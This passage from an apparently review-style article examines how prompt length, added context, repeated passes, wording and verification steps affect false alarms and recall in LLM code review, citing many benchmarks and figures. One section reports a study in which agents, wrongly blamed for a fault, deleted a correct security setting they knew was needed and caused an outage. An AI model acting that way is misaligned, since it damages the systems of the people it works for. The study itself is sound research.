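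The original prompt also contained a hint, because Crupi and colleagues showed ChatGPT only files on which people had commented. In the larger prompt, the problem file was one of many. Losing that hint could explain part of the fall in agreement with human reviewers, even if the extra code itself did no harm.

*SWE-PRBench* reports a similar decline in a more controlled test. All eight models got their best overall score with a prompt of about 2,000 tokens, which contained the code change and a summary of it. Every score fell when the prompt also included extracts from related code, and six fell again when it included outlines of the tests too. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, went from 0.190 to 0.135 and then 0.122. The two Mistral models recovered slightly at the second step according to the paper's figures, although the paper reports that all the models declined at both steps. The scores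 combine recall, precision and other measures, and the false-positive rates are averages over all three prompts, so neither shows whether the added material caused false alarms.

By contrast, OpenAI reports that giving its own code reviewer access to the whole repository (all of a project's files) and the ability to run code improved both recall and precision. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes the same system and also reports that it does better with the repository than with the code change alone. Neither account gives figures for the effect.

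Both sets of results can be right because giving a model access to a repository is different from filling its prompt with files. Crupi and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo everything at once, and it had to pick out what was relevant. OpenAI's reviewer is a newer model with special training, and it can look up a particular fact when it needs one. Before reporting that `mean` mishandles fractions, such a reviewer could run `mean([1, 2])`, get 1.5 and drop the complaint. It could also search for the function's callers to check how the rest of the program uses it. Pasting in twenty other files might not provide either piece of information.

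*AACR-Bench* provides some support for this explanation. Zhang and colleagues examined reviews in which a search tool had chosen extra code by matching words. The tool often retrieved code unrelated to the issue, and the models then did little better than with no extra code. They reliably caught only problems visible in the change itself, such as spelling errors. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage for agents that look up code as they need it.

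The effect of extra context also depends on the model. In *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall review score was 52.24 with the one file that a search ranked most relevant, 51.45 with three files and 51.63 with five. It was 52.37 with the benchmark's own choice of context. The additional files lowered Gemini's score by less than a point. The scores of GPT-5 and GPT-4o varied more with the number of files.

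Added context may help more when the model can report several issues than when it reports only one. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (2026) tested prompts that added selected context to code changes written in Go. The best combination raised the review score by 3.76 percentage points when the model listed issues, but by only 1.16 when it reported one main issue. The score doesn't measure false alarms separately.

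Asking a model to invent the missing context is risky. In Yu and colleagues' two-step prompt, the model wrote supplementary code from the description of the change, then reviewed the real file with that code in mind. Sometimes the invented code conflicted with the real project and made the known defect no longer look like a defect. Some facts will be missing no matter how many files the model can open. Trębacz notes that a reviewer won't know the developer's specific intentions and often can't see the full environment the program runs in, so it still has to guess.

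### Repeated passes

Because models vary from one run to the next, running the same review again can turn up faults that the first pass missed. It can also turn up new false alarms, and the balance gets worse with each pass. Suppose a program has ten real faults, each pass has a 50% chance of finding each one, and each pass also reports two false alarms that no earlier pass reported. On average, pooling the findings gives:

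| Pass | New real faults | New false alarms | Precision of the pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 71% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 65% |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 59% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 54% |

After four passes, the list contains more than nine of the ten faults, but three quarters of the findings the fourth pass added are false. If the model repeated the same false claims in each pass, duplicates would merge and false alarms would level off too. But real faults may run out faster than in the table, because those left after the first pass are probably harder to find.

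When a program has no faults, each repeated pass, like each extra criterion, adds another chance of a false report. If each pass independently has a 10% chance of reporting a false fault, the formula gives a 27% chance that at least one of three passes will do so.

The developers of two long-standing open-source storage programs saw this pattern in 2026, when they used Claude Opus 4.6 to review about 100,000 lines of C code. Claude seemed to stop after a certain number of issues in each pass, then found others in the next pass once the developers had fixed those. By the last pass, it was finding almost no new real issues, and false alarms and nitpicks seemed to outnumber the real ones. The developers counted 235 issues in total but gave no figures for each pass, so the trend is only their impression. Fixing faults between passes also leaves fewer to find, so false alarms make up a larger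 share of later reports even if the model produces them at the same rate.

Changing the prompt between passes can reveal faults that repeating the same prompt misses. The developers tested Claude on an older version of their code in which two functions lacked permission checks, a security hole that two human reviewers had overlooked. Two general reviews missed it, and a third that focused on security found it. When the developers limited a review to one file or module, Claude did slightly better within that part of the code but raised more false alarms, because it often didn't recognise how that part related to the rest of the program.

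These gains come from pooling the findings from all passes. Keeping only the findings that recur has a different effect on false alarms.

### Length itself

None of these experiments changes a prompt's length while keeping its content the same, so they can't show whether length itself affects false alarms. Some suggest that content matters more than length. The shortest and longest prompts in *SWE-PRBench* differ by only about 500 tokens, so length alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores.

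The results from Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. Their third prompt added little more than an instruction to use CWE as a reference, yet GPT-4's share of answers with only unconfirmed defects rose by 16 percentage points for Python and 10 for C/C++. With the much longer prompt that listed ten categories, the share rose by 12 points for Python and 13 for C/C++.

Yu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was better at identifying known defects in shorter files. With the basic prompt, it at least partly identified the defect in 20% of cases on a set of 57 relatively short files, about twice its rate on the full sets. But this result concerns the length of the file under review, and longer files also give the model more places to look and more unrelated code to comment on.

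Cutting a prompt can be harmless, at least for tasks other than review. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Anthropic reports removing over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. (A system prompt is the standing instructions a product sends with the user's request.) The company saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations, but it doesn't report how the cut affected code review or false alarms.

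Anthropic also changed more than the prompt's length. It replaced some fixed rules with general guidance and moved the instructions for code review into a separate file that the model can open when needed. It had found conflicting instructions, such as one to document code as appropriate and another not to add comments. It also says that examples of how to use a tool limit what its newest models try. A review prompt could develop the same problems as people add criteria and examples, but the coding results don't show how often that would lead to false alarms.

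Researchers could test the effect of length directly by writing each criterion once as a sentence and once as a paragraph with the same meaning, while keeping the examples, context and required output the same. They would then compare how often the model rejects sound work and accepts faulty work under each version.

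## How the wording of the request moves the threshold

A model may not report every fault it suspects. Phrases such as "list every issue" or "only serious bugs" imply a threshold for how certain or serious a suspected fault must be before the model reports it. With a lower threshold, the model reports more real faults but also more false alarms.

### Separating caution from skill

Signal detection theory distinguishes the threshold from the ability to tell good work from bad. Imagine that every artifact gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, and that faulty artifacts give more of it on average. *Sensitivity*, or *d′*, is the distance between the average for faulty work and the average for correct work, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, or *c*, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects. As before, let *r* be the share of faulty artifacts that the reviewer rejects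 and *f* the share of correct ones. If suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of work, then

$$d' = z(r) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(r) + z(f)]$$

where *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A negative *c* means a readiness to reject.

A reviewer that rejects 84% of faulty programs and 16% of correct ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. If a new prompt lowers *c* to −0.5 and leaves *d′* unchanged, the reviewer will reject 93% of the faulty programs and 31% of the correct ones. It catches more bugs but is no better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a single accuracy score can't show whether a judge has become better at telling good work from bad or more inclined to find fault.

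Wording seems to affect mostly the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports on prompts meant to push models towards one answer. The prompts reliably shifted the criterion in all 14 comparisons where the models were not already giving nearly the same answer every time, but reliably shifted sensitivity in only three of them.

Shahriar and colleagues found much the same in code security. They reworded the task, attributed the same code to a principal security engineer or a newly hired junior developer, or added an earlier scan's verdict. These changes shifted recall and the false-alarm rate by nearly equal amounts, while precision barely changed. Task wording had the largest average effect, followed by the earlier verdict and then the stated author. Most models were more likely to report a vulnerability when a cue suggested there was one, but some were less likely to do so when the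 cue was the stated author or the earlier verdict.

Applying the formulas to Jin and Chen's average rates gives a *c* of about −0.50 for the verdict-only prompt and −0.84 for the explain-and-fix prompt, while *d′* falls from 1.40 to 1.14. The longer prompt therefore seems to have made the models more likely to report faults and slightly worse at telling faulty work from correct work, though these estimates are rough because the rates are averaged over five models and three benchmarks.

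### One function, four requests

Take the original, faulty `mean` function, and suppose a model has noticed five possible faults:

- It crashes on an empty list.
- It doesn't round the result.
- It could use `sum`.
- It drops fractions (which is false).
- It should reject lists that contain text (which the requirement never mentions).

| Request | What one would expect | What the evidence covers |
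|---|---|---|
| List every issue | All five, or nearly all | An account of GPT-5 reviewing code, without figures |
| List only serious bugs | The crash, perhaps the claim about fractions, perhaps not the rounding | The same account, and vendors' experience |
| List five issues | All five | An experiment on grammar, not code |
| List any issues, or answer "none" | Much the same as for "every issue" | Use of the option in code review, but no controlled test of it |

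The second request, to report only serious bugs, shows why severity and truth need to be treated separately. The claim about fractions would describe a serious bug if it were true, so a model that believes it has no reason to leave it out. The request should more reliably remove the remark about `sum`, but it may also remove any mention of the missing rounding, a real fault that a model could easily consider small.

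The requests would differ more if `mean` were corrected. A model told to list five issues could then comply only by reporting nitpicks and false claims, while the right answer to the fourth request would be "none".

### Everything, or only what is serious

Trębacz, an OpenAI researcher, says in a talk that the most basic setting a code reviewer needs is the number of issues it reports. GPT-5 produces a long list with high recall and low precision when told to output every possible issue. Telling it to focus on serious bugs that the developer would surely fix raises precision and lowers recall. The talk gives no figures, so the size of this trade-off is unknown. The narrower instruction also combines two thresholds, one for the bug's severity and one for the model's confidence.

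Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, a guide for developers, describes the same trade-off but puts more emphasis on the lost recall. It warns that Opus 4.8 may follow phrases such as "only report high-severity issues", "be conservative" or "don't nitpick" more closely than earlier models did. The model might investigate just as thoroughly and find the bugs, but leave out those it judges to be below the threshold. Recall could therefore drop when a team uses a prompt written for an older model with a better one.

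Anthropic recommends asking the model to report every issue, including uncertain and minor ones, with a confidence level and an estimated severity for each, so that a later step can filter them. Its guide gives no figures for how much this helps, but the argument for it is good, because a later step can keep a real bug listed with low confidence only if the model reports it in the first place. The same instruction will also produce more false alarms, and without a good filter, whoever reads the review has to sort through them.

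CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, reported that critical findings fell from 35 to 29 when it tested Opus 4.8. Its working explanation, which also appears in Anthropic's guide, was that the model follows conservative instructions literally. Major findings also fell, from 119 to 81, but minor findings and nitpicks both roughly doubled. This fits the explanation poorly, because a model that was withholding everything below a high threshold should have produced fewer of those. Perhaps Opus 4.8 gave similar problems lower severity ratings. Running the model with a broad and a narrow prompt on the same code changes would help settle this.

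### Asking for a set number of faults

The clearest experiment on wording is a study of grammar checking, *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026). It gave six models 123 four-sentence passages from essays by learners of English. An annotator had found three to seven errors in each passage. One prompt asked whether the text had any errors and, if so, to list them. Another stated that the text had errors. Three more stated exactly how many errors it had, with one giving the right number, one a number two too high and one a number two too low.

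These are the average numbers of errors the models reported, relative to the annotator's count:

| Model | Asked whether there are errors | Told there are errors | Told two too many | Told two too few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +1.2 | +2.1 | +2.0 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.3 | +7.9 | +2.0 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +2.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +2.7 | +1.9 | −1.7 |
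| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.3 | −2.4 | −2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.8 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The GPT and Claude models closely followed the number of errors stated in the prompt. When that number was too high, they reported exactly that many errors in 93% to 100% of cases. The Gemini models hardly reacted to the number, but they reported too few errors under every prompt, so they may just have had a strong tendency to give short lists.

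Stating a number of errors in the prompt can shorten a model's list as well as lengthen it. GPT-5.4 reported about 12 errors per passage when asked the neutral question and about 7 when told a number that was two too high. Even that inflated number was well below what the model listed when given no number.

Telling the models the right number of faults improved their counts much more than their corrections. In a follow-up with 83 of the passages, agreement with the annotator's count rose by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score for making the right corrections rose by 0.04. If a study tells a model how many faults to find and then grades it on how many it lists, the grade partly measures whether the model can repeat the number it was given.

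Understating the number was more useful, because the GPT and Claude models then matched the annotator's corrections better than when asked the neutral question. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score, which weights precision more than recall, rose from 0.28 to 0.56. Dropping findings at random would have lowered recall and left precision about the same, so the score should have fallen. The models therefore seem able to rank their own findings to some extent. These scores rely on a rough method of matching short descriptions to the annotations.

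Yang also gives an example of a model filling a quota. When GPT-4o was asked neutrally about a passage with four annotated errors, it reported only one, the word "theirselves". When told that the passage had six errors, it reported the same one and added five others. None of the five was among the three it had missed. One was a complaint about an article before "depression", where the original was fine, and the other four concerned spaces before punctuation marks.

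Yang describes the spaces as nonexistent, but Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported spacing problems in another passage, without a quota. The text sent to the models may therefore have contained stray spaces, which would make those four findings trivial rather than invented. Either way, the quota didn't help GPT-4o find the errors it had missed.

The experiment used only short passages by language learners, and the requested number of faults was always within two of the actual number. Asking a model to find five faults in a program that has none would be a harsher test.

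### The option to answer "none"

A request for problems can state that an empty answer is acceptable. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a simple prompt that tells the model not to comment if the code is satisfactory, and a detailed prompt that tells it to state explicitly that it found no issues. The explicit statement is more practical, because silence could also mean that the review failed to run.

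Whether a model takes the option to approve the work depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. In Crupi and colleagues' study, ChatGPT rarely approved the code with the original prompt, but approved it much more often when the prompt contained more code or asked only about method names. The study included no sound code, so it did not test whether ChatGPT approves code when it should.

Yang's first two prompts come close to testing the option of answering "none", since one allows for an error-free text and the other rules it out. The difference was small, and ruling out an error-free text reliably raised the count only for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 0.6 errors each. But every passage contained errors, so "none" was never the right answer. The option should matter most on sound work, so a proper test would use sound work and the same prompt with and without the sentence about answering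 "none".

### Telling the model that the work is faulty or sound

A prompt that states that work is faulty goes further than one that asks for faults. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents respond when someone wrongly blames their finished work for a later problem. Each of its 365 tasks starts from work known to be correct. The agent can see the reasons for the work and its history, but it can't reach the systems that hold the facts disproving the accusation. The accuser doesn't say what to change. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

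In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for a mismatch and asked the agent to sort it out. The agent found no replacement certificate and recognised that deleting the setting would disable secure connections to the site. It deleted the setting anyway and caused an outage.

Among 14 models running in Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.7 damaged correct work most often, in 60.06% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and make the change, while stronger models often damaged the work after finding the evidence that supported it. A model may thus act on a false accusation even when it has the information to doubt it, much as models accept other false premises.

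These results don't give a false-alarm rate for review. The agents were responding to a complaint about a specific failure, sometimes under pressure from someone in authority, and could not check whether the complaint was true, whereas a reviewer can usually inspect the work. But many real prompts also contain an accusation, such as "this function is giving wrong totals, find the bug", and the bug is sometimes somewhere else. Mao and colleagues found that a short rule about evidence reduced false admissions of blame.

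Telling the model that most work is sound, which is true in many projects, may reduce false alarms, but it could also make the model too lenient. *Represented but misread* compares base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, with their finished versions. When a prompt stated how common an answer was, the base models gave this too little weight, while the finished versions in five of the six model families gave it too much. A model told that 95% of changes are fine might therefore approve more of the faulty 5% than that figure justifies.

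### Asking for leniency

Models can follow a more lenient standard when the prompt spells it out. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models judged whether items were safe, using strict rules and then lenient ones. Loosening the rules changed 32.0% of Claude Haiku's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, with the other two models in between. At least 99% of the changes were from unsafe to safe. Verdicts changed more often on ambiguous items than on clear ones, as expected if the models are applying a threshold.

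In the hotel summary study by Schmidtová and colleagues, models marked more errors when the researchers asked them to be more lenient and showed them an example of a correct summary. The paper reports this in one sentence, without figures or a breakdown by model. The researchers made both changes together, so the example could have caused the increase. The example might have set a standard that other summaries failed to meet, or the additional talk of errors might have drawn the models' attention to them.

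One unquantified result can't show that asking for leniency backfires in general, but it is weak evidence against the idea that an example of sound work will make a model report fewer faults. The safety judges also had an easier task, because they received rules that defined the new threshold and had to give only a verdict. An instruction to "be lenient" doesn't specify how far to move the threshold, and an open-ended list of faults gives the model many more chances to misjudge it.

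### Naming what to report and what to ignore

"Be conservative" and "report important issues" are vague in the same way. For teams that want the model to do its own filtering, Anthropic suggests a concrete rule: report any bug that could cause incorrect behaviour, a failed test or a misleading result, and leave out only matters of pure style or naming. Under this rule, the model should clearly report the missing rounding in `mean` and leave out the remark about `sum`, whereas "be conservative" doesn't settle either case.

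The rule would not stop the false claim about fractions, because that claim describes incorrect behaviour. A prompt needs a standard of evidence to stop it. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its review product, suggests requiring the model to cite the file and line for any claim about what code does, so that it can't infer the behaviour from a name. For small functions, a prompt could ask for an input that produces the wrong output. A model that tried `mean([1, 2])` might notice its mistake, though it might also miscalculate the result.

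Anthropic also suggests limiting minor comments to five per review and giving only a count of the rest. Unlike a request for five issues, this limit lets the model report fewer, and serious bugs don't count towards it. The limit makes a review shorter but doesn't make its findings more accurate. It also depends on the model's labels, since a nitpick labelled important doesn't count towards it.

In *Effective AI code suggestions*, Qodo, another company that sells a review tool, describes asking a model for up to five suggestions per pull request. Bugs and security problems were to come first and style improvements second, under the same limit. Style suggestions still dominated the results, and the model sometimes classified them as major. Adding instructions such as "don't suggest documentation improvements" didn't help, and neither did having the model score each suggestion's importance.

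The company then told the model to report only major problems and bugs, and to return an empty list if it found none. The company says that the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose by 50%, and that the share of pull requests with at least one accepted suggestion rose by 11%.

Qodo is describing its own product, and it doesn't name the model, give the number of pull requests or report how many real bugs the new prompt missed. A tool can also easily raise its acceptance rate by reporting less. If it goes from four suggestions per pull request with 20% accepted to two with 30% accepted, developers accept fewer suggestions in total. The 11% rise is more persuasive, because it suggests that style comments had been displacing useful findings. But the new prompt dropped the style categories and also let the model return an empty list, so we can't tell from Qodo's figures which change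 had the larger effect.

Qodo's success with "only major problems" is compatible with Anthropic's warning about similar phrases, because acceptance rates cover only the suggestions developers see, while the warning is about bugs that are never reported to them. The models may also differ in how closely they follow instructions. If Qodo's model tended to ignore mild instructions, it may have needed a blunt one, but the same wording could make a more literal model withhold too much.

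Qodo found exclusions futile, but Anthropic recommends listing things to skip, such as generated files and anything that automated checks already enforce. Some of these are much easier to apply than a ban on a topic. A tool can identify generated files by their folder and remove them before the model reviews the code. It is harder to tell whether a comment is about documentation, and banning such comments puts the topic in the prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises telling a model what to do instead of what not to do, although its example concerns formatting.

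Each rule also makes the instructions longer, and Anthropic warns that a long file of review rules dilutes the most important ones. It tells teams to rate findings and adjust their limits once a month. It publishes no measurements of how well any of these rules works.

### Rewording the same request

Prompts that mean the same thing can set different thresholds. In *Represented but misread*, a second way of stating how common an answer was moved the finished version of Gemma 3 4B in the same direction as the first, but only about half as far. Anyone who had tried only one wording would have badly misjudged the size of the effect.

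Yes-or-no verdicts can hide such shifts. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much rewording changes the answers of models acting as judges, notes that a move from a confident "yes" to a hesitant one leaves the recorded answer unchanged. On a five-point scale, the same drift can change the score. Most of the changes it found on such a scale were one point, and some models were much more sensitive to rewording than others. A reviewer whose verdicts look stable may therefore be close to its threshold on many artifacts, so that slightly stronger wording would change many verdicts at once.

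This makes it risky to copy a prompt from one model to another. Anthropic tells developers to assume that advice naming a specific model was measured on that model, and to test it again before using it with another. A test of a review prompt needs both sound and faulty work, and several wordings of each request.

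## Checking each finding before it is reported

Asking a model for every possible fault, as Anthropic recommends, makes sense only if the results are filtered afterwards. In a two-stage review, one prompt gathers candidate findings, and a *verification step* then tries to refute each one. The review includes only the findings that this step fails to refute. The first prompt can therefore ask for doubtful findings too, because nobody has to read its raw output.

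Suppose the first prompt produces 20 candidates, and 8 of them are real faults. The verification step keeps 90% of the real ones and 25% of the false ones.

| | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 8 | 12 | 40% |
| Findings in the review | 7.2 | 3 | 71% |

Checking each finding removes nine of the twelve false alarms, but it also removes slightly less than one real fault on average. It can't recover any fault that the first prompt missed.

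If *k<sub>r</sub>* is the share of real candidates that the step keeps and *k<sub>f</sub>* the share of false ones, then

$$\left(\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\right)_{\text{after}} = \frac{k_r}{k_f}\times\left(\frac{\text{real}}{\text{false}}\right)_{\text{before}}$$

In the example, *k<sub>r</sub>*/*k<sub>f</sub>* is 3.6, so the ratio of real to false findings rises from 0.67 to 2.4. A step that kept 45% of the real candidates and 12.5% of the false ones would give the same precision but lose more than half of the real faults, so precision alone isn't enough to judge a verification step.

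The benefit also depends on how many candidates are listed and how many of them are real. If 18 of the 20 candidates were real, the same step would remove, on average, 1.8 real faults and 1.5 false alarms. If the first prompt produces four candidates for a sound program, all four are false. A step that judges each independently would remove all of them only 32% of the time (0.75<sup>4</sup>), so about two thirds of such programs would still get at least one false alarm.

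### Asking for evidence

The check that takes the least extra work goes into the first prompt. Jin and Chen suggest making the reviewer cite the exact part of the requirement that the program violates and give an input on which the program fails, with the resulting output. They also suggest separating possible risks from confirmed violations. They did not test these ideas.

The two demands would stop different false alarms. In the review of `mean`, the complaint that the function should reject lists containing text fails the first demand, because the requirement includes nothing about text. The claim about fractions passes the first demand, because the function is required to compute the mean. But the second demand would make the model write that `mean([1, 2])` returns 1, and anyone who runs the call can see that it returns 1.5.

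A failing input can make a finding easy to check, as an example from Farrag shows. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected a recursive function that was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. It traced `gcd(35, 21)` to `gcd(14, 21)` and showed that the next call would use the same two numbers again, so the function would never finish. A programmer can confirm this by hand in a minute.

Unless someone checks the evidence, though, it is only as reliable as the model that wrote it. The model might misread the passage it cites or predict an output that the program never produces. Strictly requiring a failing input could also keep the model from reporting real faults that are hard to reproduce, such as an error that occurs only when two people save a file at the same moment. For those faults, the prompt could let the model cite a line of code and explain how the failure happens.

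### Having a model judge each finding

The verification step can be another request to a model, which receives the work and a finding and judges whether the finding is right. Lu and colleagues built several such judgements into their C++ review system:

1. Three reviewers, all running the same model in the main tests, list comments on the code. They score each comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake and how serious it is. Low scores mean a nitpick, a fake problem or a trivial one.
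2. The system discards comments that score 4 or lower on either of the first two questions, then keeps each reviewer's five most serious comments.
3. A "meta-reviewer" merges the lists and drops comments that only one reviewer made.
4. A "validator" looks at the code again, rescores the remaining comments on the same questions and removes those with low scores.

The test used real code changes that later caused losses for the company. These are the results with Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model tested. A "key bug" is the fault that caused the loss, and the false alarm rate includes irrelevant comments as well as wrong ones.

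| Comments counted | Key bugs found | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All comments by one reviewer | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| After that reviewer's own scores | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| That reviewer's five most serious | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| Three reviewers, after the validator | 20.0% | 75.4% |

The reviewers' scores for their own comments removed few false alarms. The validator lowered the false alarm rate more, but it also dropped a large share of the key bugs. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 45 test changes, so the validator dropped 5 of the 14 key bugs that had reached it. Lu and colleagues attribute such losses mainly to context carried over from earlier steps, comments attached to slightly wrong lines, limits on input length and random variation in the scores.

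The false alarm rate can also improve because the system stops commenting. When the system used the smaller Llama 3.1 70B and was given more of the surrounding code, the validator removed every key bug the system had found, yet the rate fell from 88.2% to 46.7%. This is probably because a change with no comments counts as having no false alarms. With Mistral Large, the validator removed no key bugs, but the false alarm rate fell only from 91.1% to 87.1%.

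A similar design brought only a small improvement in reviews of app screens. *Visual Prompting with Iterative Refinement for Design Critique Generation* (Duan, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) divided the task among six kinds of request. One lists comments, and the next marks each comment valid or invalid. Others draw and adjust a box around the relevant part of the screen. A validation request then checks the comment and the box together. If both are wrong, the pipeline discards them, and if only one is wrong, it sends that one back for correction.

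The filtering prompt includes worked examples of what to reject, which the earlier *UICrit* test lacked. To make them, the researchers mixed invalid comments into lists of valid ones and showed the model which to remove.

Design experts gave Gemini 1.5 Pro's comments an average score of 0.45 without the extra steps and 0.47 with them, compared with 0.56 for comments by human designers. They preferred the pipeline's whole set of comments 58% of the time. The pipeline usually removed generic advice, such as a suggestion to test the design with users, but its prompt included a specific instruction to reject that kind of comment. It also removed some accurate comments, and on one screen it did so while keeping an inaccurate one.

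Models have done much better at checking alarms from static analysers, which are programs that look for bugs by applying fixed rules to code. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, collected 433 such alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers had found that 328 of them were false. In the best method, further static analysis worked out the conditions under which the program would reach the suspected bug, and a language model judged whether those conditions could occur. This removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, while keeping most of the real bugs.

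At those rates, between 7 and 20 of the 328 false alarms would remain. The methods in the study took at most two minutes and cost at most 12 cents per alarm, whereas a developer needed 10 to 20 minutes.

These results may not carry over to findings that a language model wrote. Every alarm concerned one of three precisely defined bugs, such as division by zero, so the model had to answer a narrow question. For `mean`, it would have to decide whether any other part of the program could pass the function an empty list. The static analyser also makes different mistakes from the model that checks it. When a language model checks another language model's findings, both may make the same mistake about the code.

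Anthropic sells a two-stage code reviewer. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, then the system verifies the bugs and ranks them by severity. According to the product's documentation, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and the verification step compares the candidate bugs with what the code does. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25, depending partly on how many candidates need checking.

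Anthropic reports that its own engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This probably understates the share that were false, because an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The company gives no results for the same system without verification, so we can't tell how much that step contributes. It also reports that only 31% of pull requests with fewer than 50 changed lines got any findings. This figure is more informative about over-generation, because it means the reviewer returns an empty list for most small changes.

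### Comparing several runs

Another way to check a finding is to run the review again and see whether the finding recurs. Pooling the findings from several passes adds false alarms, but keeping only the findings that recur should remove those that arise by chance.

In the earlier example, a program has ten real faults, and each pass has a 50% chance of finding each fault and adds two new false alarms. Pooling three passes gives about nine real faults and six false alarms. Keeping only the findings that appear in at least two of the three passes gives five real faults and no false alarms. That is as many real faults as a single pass finds, without the two false alarms, but it takes three times as much computation.

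Most false alarms recur, although the example assumes that none do. Farrag had second answers for 167 cases in which a model had rejected a program labelled correct, and the model accepted the program the second time in 28 of them (17%). If the rejections had been random at the rates he measured, more than 80% would have changed to acceptances. Most of them therefore reflect something stable about how the model reads the program. Some were also justified, because the programs labelled correct still included some with hidden faults.

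Rejecting a program only if the model rejects it twice would have removed those 28 cases. This rule would probably have let through few of Farrag's buggy programs. With the explain-and-fix prompt, models accepted 0.8% of them on a single try, so at most about 1.6% would be accepted on at least one of two tries. The rule would miss many more subtle bugs, because a model that notices a bug half of the time will notice it twice in a row only a quarter of the time. Farrag did not test such a rule.

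Agreement among reviewers also did little to prevent false alarms in Lu and colleagues' system. The meta-reviewer was supposed to drop comments that only one reviewer had made. Even so, before validation, going from one reviewer to three raised the false alarm rate from 83.3% to 87.8%, while the share of key bugs found rose from 26.7% to 31.1%. Copies of the same model may have repeated the same false claims. Three reviewers are also less likely to leave a change without any comments, which would raise the false alarm rate as the researchers seem to calculate it.

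### Running the code and the proposed fix

Running the program can settle a disagreement that another opinion can't. When a prompt asks for an explanation and a fix, each rejection comes with a second program, and a computer can compare the two. Jin and Chen use this in their *fix-guided verification filter*, which runs whenever a model rejects a program and supplies a fix. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. It then follows these rules:

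| Submitted program | Model's fix | Decision | Example with `mean` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accept the program | The function is correct, and the fix only replaces the loop with `sum`. |
| Passes | Fails | Accept the program | The function is correct, but the fix rounds to a whole number. |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection | The function crashes on an empty list, and the fix returns 0. |
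| Fails | Fails | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the model again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, keep the rejection. | The fix handles an empty list but still doesn't round the result. |

The first rule is based on the idea that repairing a faulty program should change its output. If the model's "repair" changes no output, the model probably rejected the program for no good reason. The rule fails when the program has a real fault but the model's fix doesn't correct it, because the two versions then also behave alike. Both may pass weak tests, and the filter will then accept a buggy program that the model rightly rejected.

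These are the average results for Jin and Chen's five models with the explain-and-fix prompt:

| Benchmark | False rejection before | False rejection after | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter more than halved false rejection on every benchmark, and false acceptance rose slightly. Some of the smaller changes must have another cause. Gemini's false acceptance on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, but the filter only turns rejections into acceptances, so it can't lower false acceptance.

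The result is also less surprising than it looks, because the filter uses the same tests that are meant to determine which programs are correct. Anyone with a reliable set of such tests could run them on the program and skip the review. The filter is more interesting if it works with the information a reviewer normally has.

Farrag tested this with his six newer models and the audited Python programs. The models had rejected correct programs 195 times, and the filter reversed 62 of those rejections:

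| What happened when the filter ran both versions | Cases | Rejection reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs on every generated input | 39 | Yes |
| The fix failed where the program did not | 23 | Yes |
| Different outputs on a generated input | 82 | No |
| The program failed on an input that the fix could handle | 35 | No |
| Inconclusive | 16 | No |

False rejection fell from 12.5% to 8.6%, and false acceptance rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. False rejection also fell to 8.6% when the filter had only the examples in the requirement. The filter did not need the hidden tests because most of its reversals came from comparing the two versions on generated inputs.

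A reduction of about a third is much smaller than Jin and Chen's, but many of the rejections that the filter kept were right. Farrag examined the 82 cases where the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs. In 64 of them, the requirement allowed the input that produced the difference. It supported the fix's output in 57 of those 64 cases and the original program's in only 2. The inputs included very large whole numbers, negative numbers and text with accented or other non-English characters. On programs that still had no confirmed defect after his corrections, the filter reversed 30 of 58 rejections (52%). That figure includes programs whose correctness he couldn't settle.

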